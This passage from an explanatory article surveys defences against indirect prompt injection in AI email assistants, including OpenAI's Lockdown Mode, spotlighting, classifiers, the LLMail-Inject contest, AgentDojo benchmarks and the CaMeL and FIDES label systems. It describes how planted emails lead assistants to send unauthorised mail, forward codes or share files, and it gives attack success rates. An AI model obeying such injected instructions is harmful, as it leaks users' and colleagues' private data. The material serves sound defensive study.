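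Willison concludes from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. He is right, and OpenAI more or less concedes this in its own description of the mode. The default is still reasonable for some users, because public evidence of real thefts through assistants is very thin, while they would lose live browsing and Deep Research immediately by turning the mode on. But that trade-off could change quickly if criminals found an attack that worked, because they could send it to a million people almost as easily as to one.

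There appear to be no public figures on how many people have turned on Lockdown Mode. Figures on how often they switch it off for a chat would be at least as useful, because the number of users would be a poor measure of protection if people regularly unlocked the chats in which they handled private email.

### What an "Elevated Risk" label marks

OpenAI announced "Elevated Risk" labels together with Lockdown Mode. The labels, which include an exclamation mark inside a shield, appear on certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, these features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. OpenAI intends to remove a label once it judges that better safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use.

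OpenAI's example is network access in Codex, which a developer can allow so that Codex can look up documentation online. The settings page where the developer makes this decision shows the risk label with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. The developer can also reduce the risk without giving up the feature by limiting Codex to a list of permitted sites.

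The label applies to the feature, however, not to what the feature later reads. If a labelled feature had access to Farah's mailbox, the warning would be the same for every message, so she couldn't use it to tell which of the week's emails came from strangers or which had influenced her summary. She would need information about each message, which OpenAI can't provide on a settings page she sees before the messages arrive.

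### Informed choice and who bears the loss

OpenAI argues that some users are comfortable with these risks and that people should be able to decide, especially when they work with private data. This is a reasonable position. A programmer experimenting with public code has little to lose from network access, and a ban would restrict them as much as a hospital handling patient records. A consistent warning is also better than letting people learn about the risk from the news.

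The label, an orange icon, shows that the risk is higher than usual but not how much higher, so users lack the information to make an informed choice. OpenAI tests its products against prompt injection and could publish how often attacks succeed against each labelled feature. Those rates would be imperfect, since attackers adapt, but they would give users more information than the icon does.

OpenAI also offers labelled features on an "optional and early access basis", outside the standard representations and warranties it makes for its generally available services. It tells people to turn them on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. This leaves users to judge a risk that OpenAI describes as not fully addressed, even though OpenAI designed the features and knows more about how they fail.

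Warning users with a label and letting them decide seems acceptable for a developer who gives Codex access to three documentation sites. It would be much harder to defend for a feature that read somebody's mailbox, because a mailbox also contains other people's secrets. If Farah accepted the risk and the attacker learned her colleague's salary, the colleague would bear part of the loss without having seen the label.

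## Marking and filtering untrusted email before the model reads it

Lockdown Mode mainly takes effect after the model has read a stranger's email. Before the model reads the email, developers can also mark it as untrusted, screen it with a classifier or pass on only the parts the task needs.

Suppose Gita asks her assistant when her hotel booking starts, and the hotel's email gives the date somewhere in two pages of terms and offers. With marking, the model gets the whole email, marked as coming from outside. A simple classifier either passes or blocks the whole email. A system that passes on only the needed fields gives the model just the date.

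With these defences, the assistant can still give Gita some help with outside mail, which it can't do under Microsoft's block on external email. But unlike the block, they all rely on a language model or classifier to interpret the stranger's text correctly.

### Marking text as untrusted

Microsoft calls marking "spotlighting". *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, each with an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that every part of the text carries the mark. Encoding converts the text into a standard code, which the model has to decode.

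Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a particular word. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without marking, more than half of the attacks worked. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking didn't affect the model's scores on ordinary language tests, but encoding lowered them considerably, so the researchers recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

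These were simple attacks, written in advance, on models that companies have long since replaced. An adaptive attacker, who sees how a defence responds and tries again, is a much harder test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that fixed attacks beat spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95%.

Google's researchers tried marking an email's sender, subject and body, since an outsider controls all three. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the wording that triggers the model. The marks may therefore do less than their designers hoped to help the model understand who wrote the text.

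### Screening with a classifier

Google and Microsoft screen incoming text with classifiers. A classifier typically gives each text a score, and software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more genuine email, because ordinary business messages often contain instructions too, such as a supplier's request to confirm an order by Friday.

Even a low false-alarm rate blocks many genuine messages, because almost all email is harmless. If a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of genuine messages, an assistant in an office that receives 1,000 of them a week will miss 50, and in most weeks there may be no attack to catch.

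### LLMail-Inject, a contest between attackers and filters

Microsoft tested several defences in a public contest that ran in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different texts.

Each submission was an email to a simulated user, whose assistant could read and send mail. Contestants had to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for. Their email had to turn up in the assistant's search, get past the defences and make the model call its sending tool with the right recipient and content. The contest had four scenarios.

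| What the user asked for | Emails the assistant read | What the contestant had to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the two latest emails | Two, always including the contestant's | Send a set message to a set address |
| A summary of the ten latest emails | Ten, always including the contestant's | The same |
| Information about a project | The ten most relevant | The same |
| Information about a quarterly budget | The ten most relevant | Send out a profit forecast from another email |

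Contestants couldn't see the assistant's answer, but they knew which defences they faced and learned which steps had worked. Failed attempts carried no penalty. A criminal rarely gets such detailed feedback, so in this respect the contest was a harder test of the defences than real email would be.

Besides spotlighting, the organisers used three detectors. Prompt Shield is Microsoft's commercial text classifier. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the email to detect signs that its task has changed. The third, an LLM judge, is a language model told to decide whether the email is an attack. Some levels combined all of these defences.

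Fewer than 1% of the first round's 370,724 submissions succeeded. That rate is a poor measure of the assistant's safety because teams could keep trying until something worked. The share of teams that eventually succeeded is more useful, and the table gives it for the budget scenario with GPT-4o mini, one of the contest's two models. The next column covers all four scenarios and counts only teams that eventually succeeded. The last column shows how many of the first round's working attacks each detector caught when the researchers ran them again.

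| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Attacks caught afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given | Not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 17% | Not given | 99.8%, detectors only |

The LLM judge was clearly the best single defence, though Abdelnabi and colleagues note that it costs much more to run than a text classifier. Combining defences helped further. Of the emails the detectors flagged, about 19% would have made the assistant call its sending tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. Even an imperfect detector therefore made the attacker's job harder, because emails that looked harmless enough to pass were much less likely to control the model.

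For the second round, which used only the two summary scenarios, the organisers strengthened several defences at once. Nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini, but the researchers can't tell which changes helped. The contestants had also improved. An updated Prompt Shield caught 68% of the working attacks from the first round but only 49% of those from the second.

### The contest emails and newer models

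Both of the contest's models are now old. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails on models that weren't in the contest, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on patterns from the contest, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4 mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. They didn't revise the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

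The results also depend heavily on the test. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, obeyed 32% of the contest emails in the replay. But *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports that it obeyed none of 4,300 contest emails when the user asked it to summarise them and flag anything suspicious. The request to flag suspicious content may have helped the model resist the attacks, and most people asking for a summary wouldn't think to include it.

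### AgentDojo's two measures

An assistant that refuses to read email will resist every attack in it, so a useful test must also measure how much work the assistant gets done. *AgentDojo*, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), measures both. It simulates a workspace with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, as well as banking, travel and Slack environments. The assistant gets tasks such as counting a day's appointments, and encounters planted instructions to do something else, such as forward a security code.

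The first measure is the share of user tasks the assistant completes, with or without an attack. The second is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. Ordinary software checks both, mainly by comparing the workspace before and after the assistant acts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack could mislead it too.

The first version paired 97 user tasks with attacks to make 629 test cases. A later version has 949, including 560 set in the workspace, according to *SecOPD* (2026).

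In 2024, the best model completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), which builds on the benchmark, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 89.5%. Fixed attacks succeeded against that model less than 10% of the time. Adding a classifier called PIGuard stopped all of them but cut completed tasks to 54.4%, a loss of more than a third. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the classifier in place.

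In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on AgentDojo and found that the old fixed attacks almost never work. They then tried attacks whose intended result looks more like what the user asked for, such as scheduling the right payment for the wrong day.

| Model | Fixed attack, one try | Task-like attack, one try | Task-like attack, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
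| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

A payment on the wrong day is usually less serious than a stolen security code, and the two kinds of attack had different tests for success. Gong and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning turned off or set low, so some might do better in normal use. But a near-zero score against fixed attacks doesn't mean that a model will ignore every instruction in a stranger's email.

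### Passing on only the fields a task needs

Gita's assistant needs a date, and an instruction to forward her mail doesn't look like one. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) bases a defence on this difference.

1. When the assistant decides to use a tool, a language model specifies what data it expects back, in what format and within what limits.
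2. The tool returns its result, which may contain much more than that.
3. The language model extracts the data that fits the specification, and only this goes into the assistant's context.

This can't work by itself when Gita wants a summary, because summarizing requires the email's full text. For such cases, Yu and colleagues add a second step. Their software shows the text to the model separately and checks whether the model tries to use a tool. If it does, the software has the responsible passage removed or rejects the text.

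These results come from a comparison of several defences on AgentDojo. They are for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b under the most effective of the three fixed attacks tested.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 26.5% |
| Spotlighting (delimiting) | 70.1% | 23.3% |
| Classifier | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| Choosing tools in advance | 64.9% | 5.7% |
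| Parsing alone | 54.6% | 4.5% |
| Parsing and the second check | 48.5% | 0.5% |

Parsing alone stopped about as many attacks as the classifier while letting the assistant do much more. Adding the second check nearly eliminated successful attacks but could severely reduce task completion, which fell from 83.5% to 45.4% with another model, Qwen3-32B. The 0.5% figure may be optimistic, since spotlighting looked just as strong until researchers tried adaptive attacks.

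Choosing tools in advance worked surprisingly well for such a simple measure. Before the assistant reads any outside text, it decides which tools the user's request needs, and it can't use any others afterwards. An assistant asked only for a summary would have no tool for sending email.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that parsing doesn't stop an attacker from supplying a false value in the right format. A criminal's email address has the same format as any other, and the false bank details on Carla's morning list would have had the right number of digits. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that, in simulated legal work, attacks that changed an email's recipient succeeded up to 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2. Software could compare the address with a saved contact, but the saved contact would have to be reliable.

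### Why a low failure rate still matters

As with repeated messages to OpenClaw, a sender who can keep trying has a growing chance of succeeding at least once. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, or 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

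The measured success rates were 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Assuming that attempts are independent therefore gives a fairly good estimate for ten but greatly overstates the risk for 100, probably because nearly every attack fails in some cases, while others are easy to attack successfully.

Newer models are much better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test, and no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark.

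However, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 adaptive attempts in 87% of their scenarios but all 320 in only 66%. They tested the model without the additional defences Google puts around it. The attacks also asked only for harmless actions, which a model may resist less than it would resist an obvious theft.

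An attacker sending real email usually gets little feedback but can target many people. If an email had a 0.1% chance of misleading each assistant and reached a million of them, it would succeed about 1,000 times on average. That average holds even if the outcomes aren't independent, but the actual number could be very different. If all the assistants used the same model, the email might mislead none of them or a great many at once. A mail service could also recognise the campaign and block the remaining copies.

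### An approval that never happened

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even a much better filter would leave a serious problem. In their example, the sender of an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval isn't an instruction, and it may be true. The assistant should help with the refund if it is, but the same words are part of a fraud if it isn't.

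To test this, the researchers created 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed by a single clause. In one version of each pair, the sender claimed that the assistant had authority to act. Two classifiers did about as well as guessing at telling the versions apart. That isn't surprising, since they were trained to spot suspicious commands and neither version contained any. The result still supports the researchers' main point, because no amount of training would let a classifier tell from the email alone whether somebody approved a refund.

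They also used an automated attacker to refine false claims over several attempts. The attacker got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The refined emails worked against GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time without further changes.

The researchers' formal argument starts with two situations, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker has invented it. The assistant has the same information in both, so it must act with the same probability, *p*. It therefore carries out the fraud with probability *p* and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing either increases the other.

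The best reply is that the assistant can get more information. It could look for the approval in the company's expenses system, check a digital signature or ask the user. The two situations would then look different, and the proof wouldn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this. They say their theorem doesn't show that indistinguishable cases will always exist, but they expect such cases to become more common as assistants become more autonomous. They also point out that attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each method of checking covers only some of them.

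Their results show that clearer instructions also help. In another experiment, a colleague's email combined a permitted request with one that the user hadn't authorised. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had said that outside communication needed their approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

A company also doesn't have to anticipate every false claim if it bases the check on the action requested. It could require a matching record in the expenses system for every refund, however convincing the email. Software outside the model could enforce that rule, as CaMeL and FIDES do for rules about where data may go. The rule would delay some legitimate refunds, such as when a manager has approved a trip in person but nobody has entered the approval in the system.

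## Provenance labels enforced outside the model

In the research systems CaMeL and FIDES, ordinary software controls which actions an assistant can take. The software gives every value the assistant handles a provenance label, which records where the value came from and how far to trust it. Before the assistant sends an email or deletes an event, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. As with Lockdown Mode, this protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

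Security researchers call this information-flow control, meaning rules on where data with a given label may go and what it may influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, connects it to computer security research from the 1970s. It is hard to apply to an assistant because nobody can be certain which parts of a stranger's email affected the model's next decision, so cautious software has to treat the whole email as an influence. One email would then make the whole conversation untrusted, and the assistant could do very little afterwards. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping strangers' text away from the model that chooses actions.

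### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 design, in which one model plans and another reads. Willison describes the new system in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose Hana asks her assistant to send the notes of Tuesday's meeting to everyone who attended.

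1. The privileged model reads Hana's request and none of her data. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: find the event, extract the attendees' addresses, fetch the notes and send them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves understanding text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
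4. The interpreter stores each value with a label and keeps track of which values it derived from which others.
5. Before each tool call, a short policy function receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Instructions in a stranger's invitation can reach only the quarantined model. They can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote it earlier and never sees the invitation, but they can still change a value. In the 2023 design, an attacker could have made the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the notes would have gone there. The CaMeL paper pointed out this flaw and added the labels to deal with it.

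The separation also helps with privacy. The company running the privileged model sees Hana's request but not her notes, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on her own computer.

Because the plan exists before anything runs, software can also check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) turns CaMeL's program into a map of every path it could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the fault and tries again. This avoids reading fifty emails only to fail at the last step. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans. Checks that depend on actual values still have to wait until the program runs.

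### Calculating the labels on Hana's notes

FIDES comes from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define labels precisely enough to calculate with. A label has a trust level, either trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. When software combines two values, the result takes the lower trust level, and only people who may read both values may read the result:

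(t₁, R₁) combined with (t₂, R₂) gives (min(t₁, t₂), R₁ ∩ R₂)

Hana's own calendar entry for Tuesday lists her colleagues Igor and Jun. A stranger has sent an invitation with a similar title for the same hour, and the search for attendees also returns the address in that invitation.

| Value | Source | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Hana's file | Trusted | Hana, Igor, Jun |
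| Igor's and Jun's addresses | Hana's calendar entry | Trusted | Hana, Igor, Jun |
| The stranger's address | The stranger's invitation | Untrusted | Hana, the stranger |
| A budget figure | A finance file | Trusted | Hana, Igor |

If the assistant puts all three addresses in one list, the list is untrusted because one of the addresses is untrusted. If Hana asks the assistant to add the budget figure to the notes, the message stays trusted, but its permitted readers shrink to {Hana, Igor, Jun} ∩ {Hana, Igor} = {Hana, Igor}.

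Suppose the rule at Hana's company has two tests. The recipient's address must be trusted, and the recipient must be permitted to read the message. The software sends an email that passes both tests, asks Hana about one that fails a single test, and blocks one that fails both.

| Proposed email | Trusted address? | Permitted reader? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes to Igor | Yes | Yes | Send |
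| Notes to Jun | Yes | Yes | Send |
| Notes to the stranger | No | No | Block |
| Notes and budget figure to Jun | Yes | No | Ask |
| Notes to all three in one email | No | Not all of them | Block |

In the last row, Igor and Jun don't get the email because they are on the same list as the stranger. The assistant could avoid this by sending separate emails, so it gets more done if it keeps values separate for as long as possible.

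An untrusted label doesn't mean the stranger is dishonest. If the address belonged to a consultant who had attended the meeting, and Hana had already shared the notes with her, the consultant would pass the second test and fail only the first. The software would ask Hana, who would recognise the name.

### FIDES and the choice of rules

FIDES's planning model chooses one step at a time, as most assistants do, instead of writing its whole plan at the start. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Without reading the contents, the planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The planner can also open the variable, but the software then treats the conversation as untrusted and restricts what the assistant may do next.

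Labels protect users only if the rule that uses them is right. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let FIDES send an email if either the recipients were permitted readers or the decision to send came from a trusted conversation, wherever the address came from. Under that rule, the stranger would get Hana's notes, because the decision to send them came from her own request.

The same paper describes a stricter rule that also requires a trusted recipient, which would stop the email. The looser rule is convenient because people often write to addresses they have just received. But such a system's guarantees cover only what its rules forbid, so a company that bought one for those guarantees would need to read the rules.

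### Tasks completed, attacks stopped and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark that pairs office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 against one with FIDES's hidden variables but no rules, and none with the rules in force. These counts leave out cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly, such as when it counted an attack as successful even though the software had blocked the tool call.

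The rules also stopped every attack when the researchers added them to the ordinary assistant, but FIDES completed more tasks under the same rules, as the results for OpenAI's o1 model show.

| Environment | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
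| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84% | 44% | 61% |

The loss is large in banking but small in the workspace environment, which has the inbox, calendar and drive. FIDES averaged only 50% with GPT-4o, partly because the model often confused its variables. Better models should fix such mistakes, but many of the banking failures were by design, because the user had asked the assistant to follow instructions in a file and the rules don't let an untrusted file direct a payment.

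CaMeL's figures vary much more. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL with adapted software, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

Incomplete tool documentation may explain part of that gap. CaMeL's planner has to know the format of a tool's output in advance because it writes the code for handling that output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats and that CaMeL needs them to complete a reasonable number of tasks. Adding them is a modest, one-time job for each tool, but developers have to do it for every connector.

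CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended assistant. For the median AgentDojo task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The increase can be larger for an assistant that operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), most of CaMeL's token use came from the planner, which had to write long plans covering every situation that might arise. FIDES also had a "token count explosion" in the same tests. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient, and they suggest combining several questions to the quarantined model in one call.

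### When an email determines the next step

Both systems work best when the request determines the steps. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the assistant has to read something before it can choose its next action. Only 5% of the workspace tasks required this, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. The share is probably higher for real inboxes than for the benchmark's, because people ask for things like "sort out whatever the landlord needs".

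CaMeL's program can include alternatives, such as what to do if the landlord wants a meeting. But the privileged model can't read the landlord's email and add new steps in response.

FIDES partly solves this problem by passing very little information from the email to the planner. Suppose Hana asks the assistant to check her three latest emails and create an event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planner uses that answer to decide whether to create an event. The quarantined model then extracts the date and time into a variable that the planner never opens.

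A stranger can still cause a false "yes" that puts an unwanted event on Hana's calendar, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to delete her other events. The developers could also offer a short menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply. Each action makes the assistant more useful but gives strangers something else they might trigger. The AgentDojo results don't show how well restricted answers work, because Costa and colleagues left them out of that test.

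Another approach is to let a model judge the cases that fixed rules can't settle. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first has a model turn the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls, noting where each argument should come from. If the user asks to transfer $50, for example, the amount must be 50. Ordinary code approves any action that matches the graph. A second model examines the rest and scores how necessary each action is to the user's task. The software combines this score with three minor ones, including one for how much harm the tool could do, then approves the action, blocks it or asks the user.

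SIEVE was tested on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right action depends on what the assistant finds along the way.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33.1% |
| IPIGuard, which follows a plan made in advance | 42.5% | 2.8% |
| SIEVE | 97.5% | 5.9% |

This is a much better balance for everyday work, and SIEVE's checks used only about 27% of the tokens in each task. But SIEVE lacks the guarantee, because its second model can make mistakes. When an attacker's model rewrote each attack once using knowledge of the scoring, the attack success rate rose to 7.5%.

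The code that approves matching actions checks that a value came from the expected field. Unlike a trust label, this check doesn't cover whether a trustworthy person filled in the field. If a calendar tool returned the stranger's address in its list of attendees, SIEVE's first check could pass it.

Liang and colleagues found that all 19 successful attacks had the same cause. The user had asked the assistant to do a task described in an outside source, and the attacker had replaced the description. In one case, the user asked the assistant to follow the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had changed the event's text to call for sharing a budget file with an outsider, and the second model approved this as part of the user's request.

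A strict information-flow rule would have stopped the file from being shared, but it would also have blocked a genuine action item from the same source. The assistant had no copy of the original description to compare against, and even the user might not have known which version was real. Liang and colleagues conclude that only outside evidence, such as an authenticated version of the event, could settle that question.

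### How often the software has to ask

The CaMeL paper warns that frequent approval requests tire people, and that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison shares both worries and finds security policies hard to think through even after two decades in the field, so Hana can hardly be expected to write her own.

Labels can reduce the number of approval requests compared with an assistant that asks before every important action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals needed across all the AgentDojo tasks each assistant completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary assistant needed 48.2 on average. Adding label checks cut this to 32.4, because the software no longer asked about actions it could show were safe, and FIDES needed only 18.8. Label checks would still cause more interruptions than an assistant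 that hardly ever asks.

Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives its planner the rules so it can avoid breaking them. With the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). When nobody was available to approve anything, PRUDENTIA on o3-mini completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary assistant.

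PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action. If a colleague emails Hana a list of ten jobs, she can endorse the email once, and the assistant then does all ten without asking again. But one hasty click turns everything in the email into trusted instructions. If the email had hidden text, as the phishing emails did, Hana would be vouching for words she couldn't see, so the approval screen would have to show exactly the text the model will read. Kolluri and colleagues leave the screen's design to future work and suggest that it display the labels and the data's origin. Their approval counts also assume that the user always stops an attack, but a tired user may not.

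### Missing and mistaken labels

AgentDojo's data came without labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant that the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company labelling its own calendar and drive has no list of those places. No attacks succeeded against FIDES in the test, which shows how well the rules work when the labels are right.

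One of the banking tasks suggests how easily data can be labeled trusted when it shouldn't be. The user asked the assistant to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The labels marked amounts and dates as trusted and descriptions as untrusted. The assistant saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. This broke no rule, but in a real account, a stranger who sends a payment chooses its amount.

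Reader sets can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its readers, though someone may have shared the email more widely. The assistant refuses harmless requests if the set is too small and can leak private data if it is too large.

The paper also mentions that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no attack in it, but warns that this could weaken the guarantee. The warning deserves more emphasis than the suggestion, because if the classifier misses an attack, the rules will consistently treat the malicious document as trusted.

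Developers must also decide how much text one label should cover, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open problem. A single label for a whole calendar event is simple, but it would make the start time as untrusted as the description. For a file that several people have edited, FIDES's labels could record everyone who may have written in it instead of a single trust level. When software combines two such files, the new label would list everyone who may have written in either.

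### What proof of the sender's domain establishes

Email already has a standard, DMARC, that helps mail services detect messages that falsely use a company's domain in the sender's address. Costa and colleagues point out that DMARC could supply labels for sender addresses. An assistant could then tell whether a message that uses the domain of Hana's bank really came from the bank.

Authenticating senders would help with some requests. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants the link from a password reset email, and FIDES fails because it can't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. With authenticated senders, FIDES could return only links from the right company.

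But DMARC checks only the domain and doesn't assess the text. A criminal can register a domain, set up DMARC correctly and pass. Everyone with a Gmail address shares the same domain, so a pass there shows only that the message came through Google. Like other checks on the sender, DMARC also passes messages from hijacked accounts and text from a stranger that a colleague forwards.

Even a genuine message from an honest supplier shouldn't control Hana's assistant. The supplier has the authority to state its own prices, but not to have the assistant search her drive or pay a different account. Proof of identity is therefore most useful when a rule also specifies what the sender may influence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly suggests that signed software documentation might justify more permissive but carefully limited rules. A rule could let the supplier's authenticated emails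 fill in the price on an order and nothing else.

### False answers and indirect leaks

The quarantined model can still be wrong. If Hana asks for a summary of three emails, one of them could contain instructions that make the summary false or empty. No tool call breaks a rule, so the software has nothing to block. Costa and colleagues don't count such cases as successful attacks, because the planner's actions don't change and no data leaks. That limit is reasonable for their system, but it excludes false summaries like the one that misled Carla.

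Tallam and Miller criticise CaMeL for not checking the assistant's final answer, which could repeat an instruction from a document and lead a person to follow it. They propose scanning each answer for suspicious content. This would reintroduce the weakness of other filters, since a false invoice date looks like any other date.

*SPA* (2026) treats the screen as another destination with its own rule. Its software keeps labels on data from one request to the next and checks each item's label before displaying it. The software can't hide everything untrusted, because Hana asked what strangers had written to her. Its labels would let it mark each sentence that depends on an outsider's email, but the mark wouldn't show whether the sentence was true.

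An assistant's actions can also leak private information. If a plan contacts an outside website only when a salary is above a certain figure, the site's owner learns something about the salary from whether the request arrives, even if the request doesn't contain it. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues judge that banning such leaks completely would be too restrictive, because the assistant could hardly contact anyone after reading private data. These leaks usually reveal much less than a stolen document would, so the compromise seems sensible for most offices. Tallam and Miller suggest some partial fixes, including a cap on how often a plan may repeat a step when the number of repeats depends on a secret.

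### Trust annotations for connectors

Microsoft has published FIDES's code with a tutorial, so developers can experiment with it. Products commonly use a simpler safeguard, in which the agent asks a person before consequential actions such as deleting files or running code. Kolluri and colleagues name OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Computer Use and GitHub Copilot as examples.

An assistant that used labels would need them from every service it connects to. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that many connectors follow, already lets a connector describe its tools. The description can include four hints about a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a connector leaves out the hints, an assistant should assume the worst. Many connectors do,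 and assistants vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

These hints describe tools, whereas CaMeL and FIDES need labels on data. A read-only calendar tool is harmless in itself, but its results may include both Hana's own entry and a stranger's invitation, and the same hint applies to both.

GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed trust and sensitivity annotations that would go further. Connectors could mark the data they return, and an assistant would treat a conversation as sensitive once sensitive data entered it. This proposal and four others were still drafts in March 2026. The markings are partly meant to let an assistant detect when a conversation meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta. That could have helped in LayerX's test of Claude Desktop.

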